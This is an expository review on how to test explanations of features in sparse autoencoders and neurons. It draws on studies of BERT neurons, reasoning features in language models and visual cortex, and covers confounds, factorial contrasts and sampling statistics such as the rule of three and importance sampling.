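where $e_i$ is the strength of filter $i$'s output, $b$ is a constant and $h_{ij}$ sets how strongly filter $j$ suppresses filter $i$. This suppression is meant to explain masking, in which a background makes a faint pattern harder to see. Fine stripes, for example, are harder to see on a background of fine stripes than on one of broad stripes.

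The tuned model predicted the ratings well but got this basic effect wrong. The photographs included plenty of masking but no systematic examples of stripes of one width on backgrounds of another, so the ratings only weakly constrained the values of $h_{ij}$ that link filters for different widths.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues exposed the error with faint stripes on plain and striped backgrounds. These stimuli drive particular filters, so the researchers could see which part of the model to change. They adjusted a version in which filters for different widths suppress each other, and it still did well on the photographs. It matched only the general shape of the masking effects, so the adjustment repaired one known error but did not fully test the model. Rust and Movshon had recommended in 2005 that researchers use artificial stimuli to build a model and natural images to test it.

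### One BERT neuron with three meanings

Explanations of language models can depend on the choice of corpus in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about what a song meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

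Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear explanation. The neuron was not unusual, since the neurons the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections.

The most useful part of the study was a control in which two people looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the model's internal activity. Both people found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron stood for anything in particular.

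Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal activity, and similar sentences lie close together there. The sentences that score highest along any direction tend to come from one edge of the region, so they resemble each other. The edge of another collection's region contains different sentences.

Some patterns held across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. Chance would still produce far fewer, since a steady change would appear by chance in even one collection only 1.7% of the time. BERT's neurons therefore carried some general information,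 but reading the top ten sentences was a poor way to find it.

SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they are zero on most texts and may not activate in a given collection at all. A random direction has some value for every sentence, so every collection has ten sentences that score highest on it. But researchers still label SAE features from examples in one corpus, and those labels can be wrong for another.

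### Moving SAE features to new data

The closest test for SAE features concerns whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work had rarely tested features on new kinds of data, apart from other languages. They used an SAE with about 131,000 features for a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions. With 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, they looked for single features that distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, then tested the best features on other data.

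The best features were correct about 80% of the time on SQuAD. They also did well on equations, where "unanswerable" meant the equation contained an unknown variable. A few did well on another set of passages and on questions about the ages of real or invented celebrities. The features did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Using more features together improved the results on SQuAD, but on new data it worked no better than using the best single feature.

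The label "answerable questions" would have been too broad for most of the top features, though reasonable to someone who had looked only at SQuAD. The same SAE contained better features for some of the other tasks, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. When Heindrich and colleagues searched with BoolQ instead, the results were worse and varied more. They point out that BoolQ's unanswerable questions came from pairing a question with the wrong passage, so the BoolQ search covered only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

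This test used features chosen for a concept, so it doesn't show how often ordinary automatic explanations fail on new text. Testing explanations from web text on chat would be particularly useful, because researchers often collect examples from the web and then use the features to study chatbots. A change of format alone may cause problems. Heindrich and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bricken, Marcus and others at Anthropic, which used SAE features to detect questions about biological weapons. The detector could be less accurate when the data used to train the model, the SAE and the detector differed in format, although the features sometimes worked well in other languages.

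### A model that carried over

Some explanations hold for very different inputs. Anthropic's researchers used a grid of additions to find a rule for when one feature is active, and the same rule explained why it was active in a journal citation. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (Qiu, Schmors and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader example from vision. The superior colliculus is a part of the midbrain that helps mice escape from predators and catch prey. The researchers recorded from the ends of the nerve fibres that bring it signals from the retina, and trained a digital twin on responses to natural movies alone.

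They then tested the twin on two standard artificial stimuli, a screen that flickers at changing speeds and contrasts and a bar that moves in eight directions. The twin accurately predicted the recorded responses, including each fibre's preferred direction. The researchers had also used these stimuli to sort the fibres into types. A simple classifier recovered a fibre's type from what the twin had learned about it from movies, with an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

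This is good evidence that natural movies can contain enough information to predict responses to artificial stimuli. But it comes from an early stage of vision, and the researchers trained the twin only on the 27% of recorded fibre endings whose responses to movies were stable and reliable. They also used the twin to predict which types respond to an approaching object, but have not tested those predictions in mice.

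In marmosets, the filters fitted to movies had transferred much less well to noise. The studies used different species and artificial stimuli, but the type of model may also matter. Vystrčilová and colleagues gave each cell one fixed spatial filter. If a cell's surround becomes active only under certain conditions, the filter that fits the cell best will change with the stimulus. A deep network can learn those conditions, so one model can cover both kinds of stimulus.

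In *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons*, a missing variable explained why the receptive fields of face-selective cells in monkeys seemed to move when the type of image changed. The cells were responding unequally to parts of the face, such as the eyes and mouth, which appear in different places. In a model that included only position, this looked like a moving receptive field. When an explanation changes with the stimuli, researchers should therefore check whether it omits a variable before concluding that the cell or feature has changed.

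### Predicting responses and finding the right variable

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate how well an explanation predicts responses, on average over a given set of inputs, from whether it identifies the variable that causes them. An explanation based on the wrong variable can still predict well if that variable usually occurs with the right one in those inputs.

Suppose a feature's activation is exactly $x_1$, but an explanation uses $x_2$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The best linear prediction from $x_2$ is $\rho x_2$, and the share of variance it explains is

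$$R^2 = \rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.95, the wrong variable explains about 90% of the variance. On new texts where the two variables are uncorrelated, the same prediction has a mean squared error of $1 + 0.95^2 \approx 1.9$, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the average.

Models of the brain are especially likely to have this problem, because researchers often predict a cell's response from a weighted mixture of thousands of artificial units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization (2026)* notes that networks with the same architecture and training images tend to predict cortical responses about equally well, but may capture different aspects of them. Splitting the results by type of image, such as textures and noise, revealed few differences between the networks. In V2, limiting the number of units in the mixture revealed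 more, because the networks differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units could explain.

### Feature accentuation

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, found a more direct way to tell such models apart. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to images that would normally fool a network.

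The researchers recorded from areas of the inferotemporal cortex that respond to faces in two monkeys. They used a technique called feature accentuation, which changes a photograph to increase or reduce whatever a model responds to in it:

1. Show the monkey 800 photographs and fit a model that predicts the response at each recording site. The prediction is $\hat r(x) = w^{T}h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the network's internal activity for image $x$ and $w$ is a list of fitted weights.
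2. Choose a new starting photograph and use the gradient of $\hat r$ to find which changes to its pixels would raise or lower the prediction.
3. Make 11 versions of the photograph, with predicted responses that go in even steps from well below the original's to well above it.
4. Show these versions to the same monkey the next day, and measure how closely the real responses follow the predicted steps.

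Prince and colleagues did this with ten photographs for each of the five most reliable sites in each monkey. On ordinary photographs, the two networks had predicted the responses about equally well. On the accentuated ones, they were far apart:

| Average correlation between predicted and real responses | Robust network | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monkey 1 | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.711 | 0.308 |

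The images suggest why. Accentuating an image with the robust network to raise a response tended to strengthen the outlines of faces, while using the ordinary network changed textures such as hair and fur. Photographs of faces usually contain both outlines and textures, so a model could use either to predict the response to a new photograph. Accentuation changed one more than the other, and the cells' responses mostly depended on the outlines.

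The researchers also used Golan and colleagues' approach to make controversial stimuli, which are images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the real responses. This comparison is fairer in one way, because both networks predicted responses to the same images.

The study covers only ten sites and two networks, so it can't show how common such hidden differences are. The ordinary network was also at a disadvantage, because networks like it often react strongly to tiny pixel changes that mean nothing to an animal, and a gradient-following search will find those changes. The ordinary network may therefore have used some of the variables the cells respond to, along with others they ignore. That would explain why its correlations were low but still positive.

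Earlier experiments that synthesized images from fitted models mostly tried to drive cells as strongly as possible. Accentuation also tests intermediate levels of response. One of the researchers argues that a model can predict a cell's responses almost perfectly while relying on spurious correlations, and that a true digital twin should be able to control the cell across its whole range (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*).

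Researchers could run a similar test on a language model feature without a twin, since they can measure the feature itself. They would take an ordinary text and change only the property named in the explanation, in several steps. For the feature labelled "polite requests", they could write the same email at five levels of politeness, leaving "please" out of all of them. The activation would stay at zero at every level, even though the explanation looked very accurate on the office emails.

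## Does a contrast isolate the concept or something that accompanies it?

An email can easily stay polite without the word "please", but it is harder to remove the typical wording from a chain of reasoning and keep the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the features they have found respond to reasoning or only to the way models write when they reason.

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This text contains deductions and checks, but words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" are also far more common in it than in ordinary prose. If a feature is much more active on this text than on web pages, the contrast alone can't show whether the feature responds to the reasoning or to those words.

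### The evidence for reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) deliberately used wording to look for reasoning features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's working with formal solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the working and suggested someone thinking aloud. They hypothesised that these words mark the moments when the model reasons. They then scored 65,536 SAE features in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 by how concentrated each feature's activation was between two tokens before such a word and three tokens after it. The score favoured features that were active around many of the ten words over features tied to one.

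The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to show uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Adding one of these features to the model's activity raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is only four more correct answers. On two larger tests, the best gains were 2.2 and 4 percentage points. Nine of the ten features tested had already raised scores on one of those two tests, so the gains on that test are probably overstated. Some features also made the model's working up to 20.5% longer.

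An SAE trained on the original Llama model and ordinary text had none of the 46 features, and one trained on the same model and reasoning text had 4% of them. With both the reasoning-trained model and reasoning text, 51 to 60% appeared. The features seem to depend on reasoning training, but a model that has learned to write "wait" constantly could also develop new features for how it uses the word. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still cites the study as direct evidence that sparse features can expose reasoning mechanisms.

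In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions without an SAE. They had models work through 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activity over the labelled passages and subtracted its average over all the reasoning. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made models abandon their current approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often.

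Both sides of that comparison come from a model's reasoning, so the general differences between reasoning and web text mostly cancel. But a passage that abandons an approach often begins with "Wait", so backtracking and the word still occur together. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides some evidence that a backtracking direction can do more than produce the word. A direction derived from a model without reasoning training did not directly favour backtracking words, but it made the reasoning-trained version backtrack. Directions from later layers favoured those words more but were less effective at causing backtracking. These results concern the direction's effects and do not show what activates it.

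In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave models the same maths problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Copying a small set of features from the run with the prompt into the run without it raised the log probability of the answer.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether contrasting reasoning text with ordinary text finds features for reasoning. They compared each of two collections of reasoning text, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, with general web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in it, and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$. They took the top 100 as candidate reasoning features. The average $d$ of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04 in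 the main experiments.

For each candidate, the researchers then did the following:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the feature is most active in the reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into web text, for example by putting three tokens at the start.
3. Compare the feature's activation on 500 texts with insertions and 500 without.
4. Repeat this with eight ways of inserting the words, and keep the largest effect.

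A feature for reasoning should hardly respond, because adding three words to a web page doesn't make it an argument. The table shows the share of candidates that did respond across 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method).

| Configurations | Any effect ($d$ of at least 0.2) | Large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 main ones, with Gemma 3 and a small DeepSeek-R1 | 45–90% | 23–66% |
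| 2 with Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| 4 with Gemma 2 | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| 2 with Gemma 3 and other ways of ranking features | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The first column makes the result look stronger than it is. If activations follow bell curves, a text with the insertions activates the feature more than one without them only 56% of the time at $d = 0.2$, compared with 71% at $d = 0.8$. With 500 texts on each side, even the small effects are probably not due to chance. But a feature that responds slightly to "wait" could respond mainly to something else. The large effects are better evidence that the words activate the feature, but they are rare in Gemma 2.

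Mean activations can also be misleading here. In one configuration, inserting the words into web text closed nearly all of the gap to reasoning text in mean activation (from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on reasoning text), but only about a third of the gap in median activation (from 26 to 69, compared with 144). A few very large values must dominate the means.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

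Ma and colleagues took up to 20 candidate features from each configuration that barely responded to the insertions, and had Gemini 3 Pro propose what each one detects. Gemini then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated it most. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it produced less than a twentieth of that activation. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

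Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments as genuine reasoning features, nor any of the 126 features from the other configurations.

Some of the counterexamples are very convincing. One feature, active in passages that split a calculation into steps, turned out to respond to words such as "separately" and "individually", and was strongly active on instructions for packing china. Another was active when the model narrated its solution to a problem in which Jane has seven stickers and gives four away. It was almost inactive on a paraphrase that still subtracted four from seven but left out phrases like "I need to".

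Other cases depend on what counts as reasoning. The packing instructions describe a plan, and some people would call planning reasoning. One original passage described how the writer chose recent developments in AI, while its paraphrase began by reporting trends in the field, so the paraphrase may have removed the reasoning as well as the wording. Even so, "first-person planning phrases" would be a more accurate explanation than "reasoning" for several of these features.

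### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the wording. They divide the model's activity during reasoning into two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as "wait", which lies along a single direction. The other is the content of the reasoning, which varies between passages and spreads evenly over many directions.

In their simplified SAE, each direction has its own feature, and a penalty $\lambda$ on the total activation keeps most features at zero. If $x_i$ is the model's activity along direction $i$, the best value for that feature is

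$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every feature and sets any feature smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, and the content has the same total strength, measured by the sum of squares, spread over 100 directions. Each content direction has a typical strength of 0.1. With $\lambda/2 = 0.3$, the cue's feature keeps a value of 0.7, while each content feature is zero about 99.7% of the time. The SAE retains 49% of the cue's squared strength and about 0.04% of the content's. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, the content's expected share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

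The proof assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the content has no stable direction of its own. Models can represent very different wordings in a similar way, as when Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the same sentence in several languages. If a model represents "checking an earlier step" along one direction, the formula preserves it as well as it preserves "wait". Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

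### How much the experiments rule out

Scoring each feature by its highest activation in a text favors features that activate strongly but briefly. Suppose one feature reaches 10 on "wait" and is zero on the other 63 tokens, while a second stays at 4 on all 64. The first scores 10 and the second scores 4. Inserting the single word "wait" into a text can also give the first feature its full score. Ma and colleagues chose this measure so that long texts and repeated words would not inflate the scores, but it makes features for single words more likely to become candidates. Because 64 tokens is only a few sentences, a feature that responds only to a long argument may never activate.

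Their definition of a reasoning feature is strict, since the feature must respond reliably to reasoning, stay inactive when the same phrases appear outside reasoning, and still respond when the reasoning is reworded. Gemini could also try up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes, so the search shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Running the same search on features with well-supported labels, such as the one for Arabic script, would help show whether any feature can pass.

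The two reasoning collections produced mostly different candidate features, a result that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, their top 100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features, though chance would give fewer than one. A contrast between maths solutions and web pages finds features for maths as well as any for reasoning.

Steering doesn't settle the question either. Ma and colleagues amplified three candidate features in Gemma 3. None improved the model's score on either of two tests, and one reduced its score on hard science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Galichin and colleagues had found improvements with other features in another model. But Ma and colleagues argue that even an improvement would be ambiguous, because amplifying a feature for "wait" could make the model write that word more often, which could then prompt it to check its work.

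They also didn't retest the 46 features or the backtracking directions. They used Galichin and colleagues' SAE for the small DeepSeek-R1, but chose features from it with their own contrast. Their results give good reason to distrust a reasoning label based only on a contrast with web text, but don't show whether other methods have found something better.

They also do not rule out reasoning that is spread over many features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged a reasoning model's activity over whole sentences, which reduces the influence of single words. They trained very small SAEs on these averages to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. They then had a model without reasoning training write the answers. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they used the SAE to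 pick a kind of step and added a direction that encourages that kind of step.

This recovered about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the two versions for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's working. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models when to use each kind of step, and that a single feature is unlikely to capture this skill. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also concludes that reasoning depends on many coordinated features. Suppressing the most active ones also broke the model's mathematical formatting, so even an intervention may not separate reasoning from its presentation.

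### Faces, bodies and elongated shapes

Vision researchers have had a similar dispute about the inferotemporal cortex, the late visual area where Connor and colleagues searched for shapes. In 2020, Bao and colleagues proposed that this area in monkeys arranges objects along two axes, one from animate to inanimate and one from stubby to spiky. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* explains that these axes are the two directions along which activity varied most in one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The map would explain why some patches of cortex respond to faces, which are stubby and animate, and others to bodies, which are spiky and animate.

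But the same fact makes the evidence ambiguous. Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025) explain in *Mapping object space dimensions* that the original images included faces only among the stubby animate objects, while bodies were mostly spiky. A patch that prefers faces to bodies could therefore be responding to either category or shape.

Yargholi and Op de Beeck separated the two in 2023 with 52 pictures of faces, bodies, manufactured objects and natural objects. Each category had six stubby examples, six spiky ones and one in between. They measured elongation as

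$$\frac{P^2}{4\pi A}$$

where $P$ is the length of the object's outline and $A$ is its area. A circle scores 1, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide scores about 2. In people's brain scans, the object-selective areas carried strong information about category and animacy but little about elongation.

The scans are slow and could have missed a brief signal, so Kidder and colleagues showed the same pictures to 20 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp, which can track changes within milliseconds. The recordings contained information about elongation, but it appeared earlier, faded sooner and was weaker than information about category. When they replaced the pictures with silhouettes, elongation became the main dimension. The monkeys in the original study had also seen silhouettes, along with objects they may not have recognised. Separating shape from category removed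 the ambiguity from the images, but the relative importance of the two still depended on how much detail the images contained.

A response can also have more than two candidate explanations. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* (Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart, 2026) compared 15 properties, including animacy, size, weight and hardness, using three people's brain responses to thousands of photographs. Many of the properties were strongly correlated. All 15 produced smooth maps across the visual cortex, and none clearly explained the responses better than the rest.

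### Counting letters instead of hearing sounds

An unnoticed confound can also make a language model look like a good model of the brain. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes how models trained only on text predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. This was surprising because the models had no access to audio. Word length explained the result. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters can predict activity in a brain area that tracks the number of sounds.

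Toneva and colleagues tested this by disrupting what the model represented about word length, after which the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Someone could also test it with words whose letter and sound counts differ, such as "though" (six letters, two sounds) and "taxi" (four letters, five sounds). The two counts would predict different responses to these words. Toneva says that the researchers noticed the problem only because they already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. Researchers know much less about most features in a language model.

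### Crossing the target with its rivals

Yargholi and Op de Beeck's pictures suggest a general rule for designing contrasts. Researchers should name the properties that usually accompany the target, then vary the target separately from each of them. For reasoning and its typical wording, this is a factorial design with four kinds of text:

| | Typical wording | Plain wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
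| Reasoning | Wait, 17 is odd, so two people can't share the sweets equally. | Two people can't share 17 sweets equally, because 17 is odd. |
| No reasoning | Wait, I left 17 sweets on the table. | There are 17 sweets on the table. |

An ordinary contrast mostly compares reasoning in its usual wording with text that has neither the reasoning nor the wording. Ma and colleagues' false positives have only the wording, and their paraphrases have only the reasoning. Writing many texts of all four kinds in advance, on the same subjects, would show how often a feature responds to the reasoning and how often to the wording. A search that stops after three counterexamples can't measure this.

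Kidder and colleagues trained a classifier on brain signals to tell animate from inanimate objects, using only stubby objects, then tested it on spiky ones. The same method would work here. Researchers could use only texts with typical wording to choose a feature and the activation level that counts as "reasoning", then test both choices on plain texts. A feature that responds only to "wait" should do no better than guessing on the plain texts.

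Comparing sets of text that are more alike rules out some alternative explanations but can introduce others. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 pieces of reasoning that earned high rewards in training with 1,000 that earned low ones. Both sets have the same format, so layout and phrases like "wait" should matter less than they would if reasoning were compared with web pages. But the high-reward solutions may also be more complete, as the title suggests, so a feature that responds to a finished answer could separate the sets.

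At least five other properties could plausibly explain a feature's response to reasoning: wording typical of reasoning, mathematical content, the first person, length and layout. Crossing all five with reasoning takes 64 kinds of text, while crossing each one separately with reasoning takes only 20. But the smaller design can miss interactions among the five. For example, Gemini's explanation for one of Ma and colleagues' features was that it responds to a first-person pronoun combined with a word such as "need" or "should". If the texts that test the first person never contained those words, such a feature would stay inactive and the first person would look irrelevant.

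## How many inputs, and how varied, rule out a spurious explanation?

No finite set of inputs can rule out every rival explanation, because two explanations can predict the same activations for every text in the set and different activations for the next one. Even a design that crosses many properties leaves others out, and the feature may respond to one of those. Researchers can rule out a particular rival only with inputs for which it predicts different activations than the proposed explanation does.

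Suppose two explanations disagree on a share $d$ of the texts a researcher could draw. The probability that $n$ random draws include at least one disagreement is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

When $d$, the fraction of texts on which two explanations disagree, is small, a researcher needs about $3/d$ texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. In the sample of office emails, "polite requests" and "the word 'please'" disagreed on 3 emails in 100, so the researcher would need about 100 emails. If the researcher instead writes equal numbers of texts for all four combinations of politeness and "please", the explanations disagree on half the texts, and five draws are enough. If "Faso" always follows "Burkina" in a corpus, $d$ is zero and more texts of the same kind won't help, but more varied inputs can raise $d$.

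### Rivals worth testing

Some rival explanations come up so often with text that they are worth testing for almost any feature. The table lists seven for an imaginary feature labeled "urgent deadlines".

| Rival | What might really activate the feature | A text that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single word | "deadline" | We abolished deadlines years ago. |
| Position | The end of a message | An urgent deadline in the opening line |
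| Length | Short sentences | The same deadline in a sentence of 60 words |
| Format | Emails | The same deadline in a novel |
| Topic | Office work | The kidney has to reach the hospital by noon. |
| Language | English phrases | The same deadline in Portuguese |
| Register | Formal instructions | omg it's due tonight |

Most of these problems have already occurred in studies of real features. Ma and colleagues found supposed reasoning features that responded to single words, T-Tech found feature descriptions that left out position, and one of Tan and colleagues' agents probably mistook the format of clinical documents for symptoms.

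### Rare concepts and balanced tests

As with detection scores, a balanced mix of texts can make precision look much higher than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose a concept appears in 1 of every 10,000 tokens, and a feature is active on 90% of those tokens and 0.1% of all others. On a balanced test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, the feature is active on 900 tokens with the concept and 1 without it, so its precision is about 99.9%. In 10 million tokens of ordinary text, it is active on 900 tokens with the concept and 9,999 without it, so its precision is about 8%.

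In general, if the concept has frequency $\pi$ and the feature is active on a share $r$ of tokens with the concept and $f$ of the others,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Recall is $r$, so it stays at 90% on both tests. A balanced test can therefore measure recall, but not precision in ordinary text.

Some scores barely drop when an explanation is too broad, even when the test uses ordinary text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checked 18 scores by adding random inputs to those covered by a good explanation until it covered twice as many. Suppose the correct explanation covers 100 of a million texts and the broad one covers 200. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.99%, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67.

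Only five scores reliably detected both this change and the opposite one, in which the explanation lost half its inputs. They were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the overlap between the inputs that fit the explanation and those that activate the unit. Accuracy and AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one) failed. Almost all the scores passed the test with broad explanations when the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, so the failures came mainly from rare concepts.

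A poor choice of inputs can also make a good metric miss explanations that are too broad. With the whole dataset, correlation fell for 99.9% of units when the explanation became too broad. When half the inputs came from the unit's strongest activations and half were random, it fell for only 60%. GPT-4's scores for the neuron explanations that Huang and colleagues tested were based on this mix.

### What a run of successes is worth

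A researcher who finds no counterexamples in $n$ texts can still calculate how common they might be. If they make up a share $p$ of the population, the probability of missing them all in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a researcher who finds no counterexample in 300 random texts can say with 95% confidence that counterexamples make up less than about 1% of the population.

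Explanation tests usually include far fewer texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores each explanation with 10 random texts on which the feature is inactive. An explanation that correctly excludes all 10 could still wrongly cover up to 26% of inactive texts (the rule's approximation, 30%, is slightly high for so small a sample). If it correctly excludes 50, the limit is about 6%.

Even a 6% rate of counterexamples is high for a rare feature. Suppose a feature activates on 100 of a million texts and its explanation fits all of them. If the explanation also fits 6% of the rest, about 60,000 texts should activate the feature but don't, and recall is under 0.2%. To show that recall is at least 50% this way, the researcher would need to check about 30,000 inactive texts and find no counterexample.

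It takes much less work to search the corpus for texts that fit the explanation, without looking at their activations, and then check whether they activate the feature. If 300 randomly chosen search results all activate it, recall is probably above 99% for texts of the kind the search finds.

The rule of three assumes independent random draws, which many tests don't use. Three hundred excerpts from ten articles may provide little more evidence than ten excerpts, because counterexamples often cluster in the same article. Three hundred sentences written by a language model support a claim only about the kind of sentences that model tends to write. Texts that suggested the explanation don't count as tests of it.

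Hard negatives and optimized inputs can't show how often an explanation fails on ordinary text. Researchers choose hard negatives to expose errors, so an explanation that fails on 20% of them might fail on a much smaller share of random texts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about searches for harmful model behaviour, where finding one failure doesn't show how likely failures are.

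### Sampling some texts more heavily

Researchers can sample unevenly and still estimate a rate, as long as they know how uneven the sampling was. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups, sample from each, and weight each group's result by its share of the population:

$$\hat{m} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of group $h$ and $\bar{y}_h$ is its average result. Activation level is a convenient way to form the groups, because software can measure it for every text at little cost. Judging whether a text fits an explanation is more expensive.

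Suppose 70% of a feature's activating texts activate it weakly, 25% moderately and 5% strongly. A judge reads 50 from each group and finds that the explanation fits 20%, 60% and 100% of them. The unweighted average is 60%, but the correct estimate for all activating texts is

$$0.70 \times 20\% + 0.25 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 34\%$$

Importance sampling gives each input its own probability of selection. Researchers who want the average of a quantity $h(x)$ over a population where $x$ has probability $p(x)$ can sample with other probabilities $q(x)$, because

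$$E_p[h(x)] = E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

An input that is ten times as likely to enter the sample as it would be under $p$ counts for a tenth as much.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this method to score descriptions of image neurons over their whole range of activation. Most concepts are so rare that a small random sample often contains no examples. Choosing images in proportion to how much each one contributes to the correlation gives the least noisy estimate, but those contributions depend on the human judgements the researchers are trying to collect. They instead sampled images according to an image model's predictions of whether the concept was present, adding a small constant so that every image had some chance of selection. In the final version of the study, this cut the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13.

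A researcher might want to know how many of a million texts fit the description "urgent deadlines". A keyword filter finds 1,000 likely candidates. The researcher reads 100 of them and 100 of the other 999,000 texts. Eighty of the candidates fit, and none of the others do. Each candidate read represents 10 candidates, so the estimate is 800 texts. A random sample of 200 texts would probably have included none that fit.

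But each of the other sampled texts represents 9,990 texts, so a single match among them would have raised the estimate to about 10,800. Even with no matches, by the rule of three, the filter could have missed up to about 30,000 matching texts. The filter makes the estimate precise for deadlines described in the expected words, but the researcher still knows little about deadlines described in other words.

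*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar limit on importance sampling, which estimates how often a model produces a rare output by searching for inputs that produce it. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero. The paper also proposes fitting a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and calculating the probability from that. This method needs no example of the rare output, but it relies on the distribution being accurate far from the data.

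Mistakes by the people judging the inputs create another base-rate problem. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their crowd workers were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images and one worker says it is present, the chance that it is there is only about 6%. If workers' mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 31% when two workers say yes and 75% when three do. They therefore combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was, instead of taking a majority vote. A language model's repeated judgements are less useful than these numbers suggest, because it may make the same mistake every time.

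### Testing thousands of features at once

The risk of a false positive also grows with the number of features tested. Suppose a researcher tests all 16,384 features in an SAE for a link with sentiment and keeps those with a *p*-value below 0.01. If no feature is linked to sentiment, about 164 will pass by chance. If 50 features are linked and all of them pass, about three-quarters of the features kept will still be false positives.

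Testing many explanations of one feature makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass. If 20 wrong explanations each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The explanation that does best therefore needs to be tested again on new texts.

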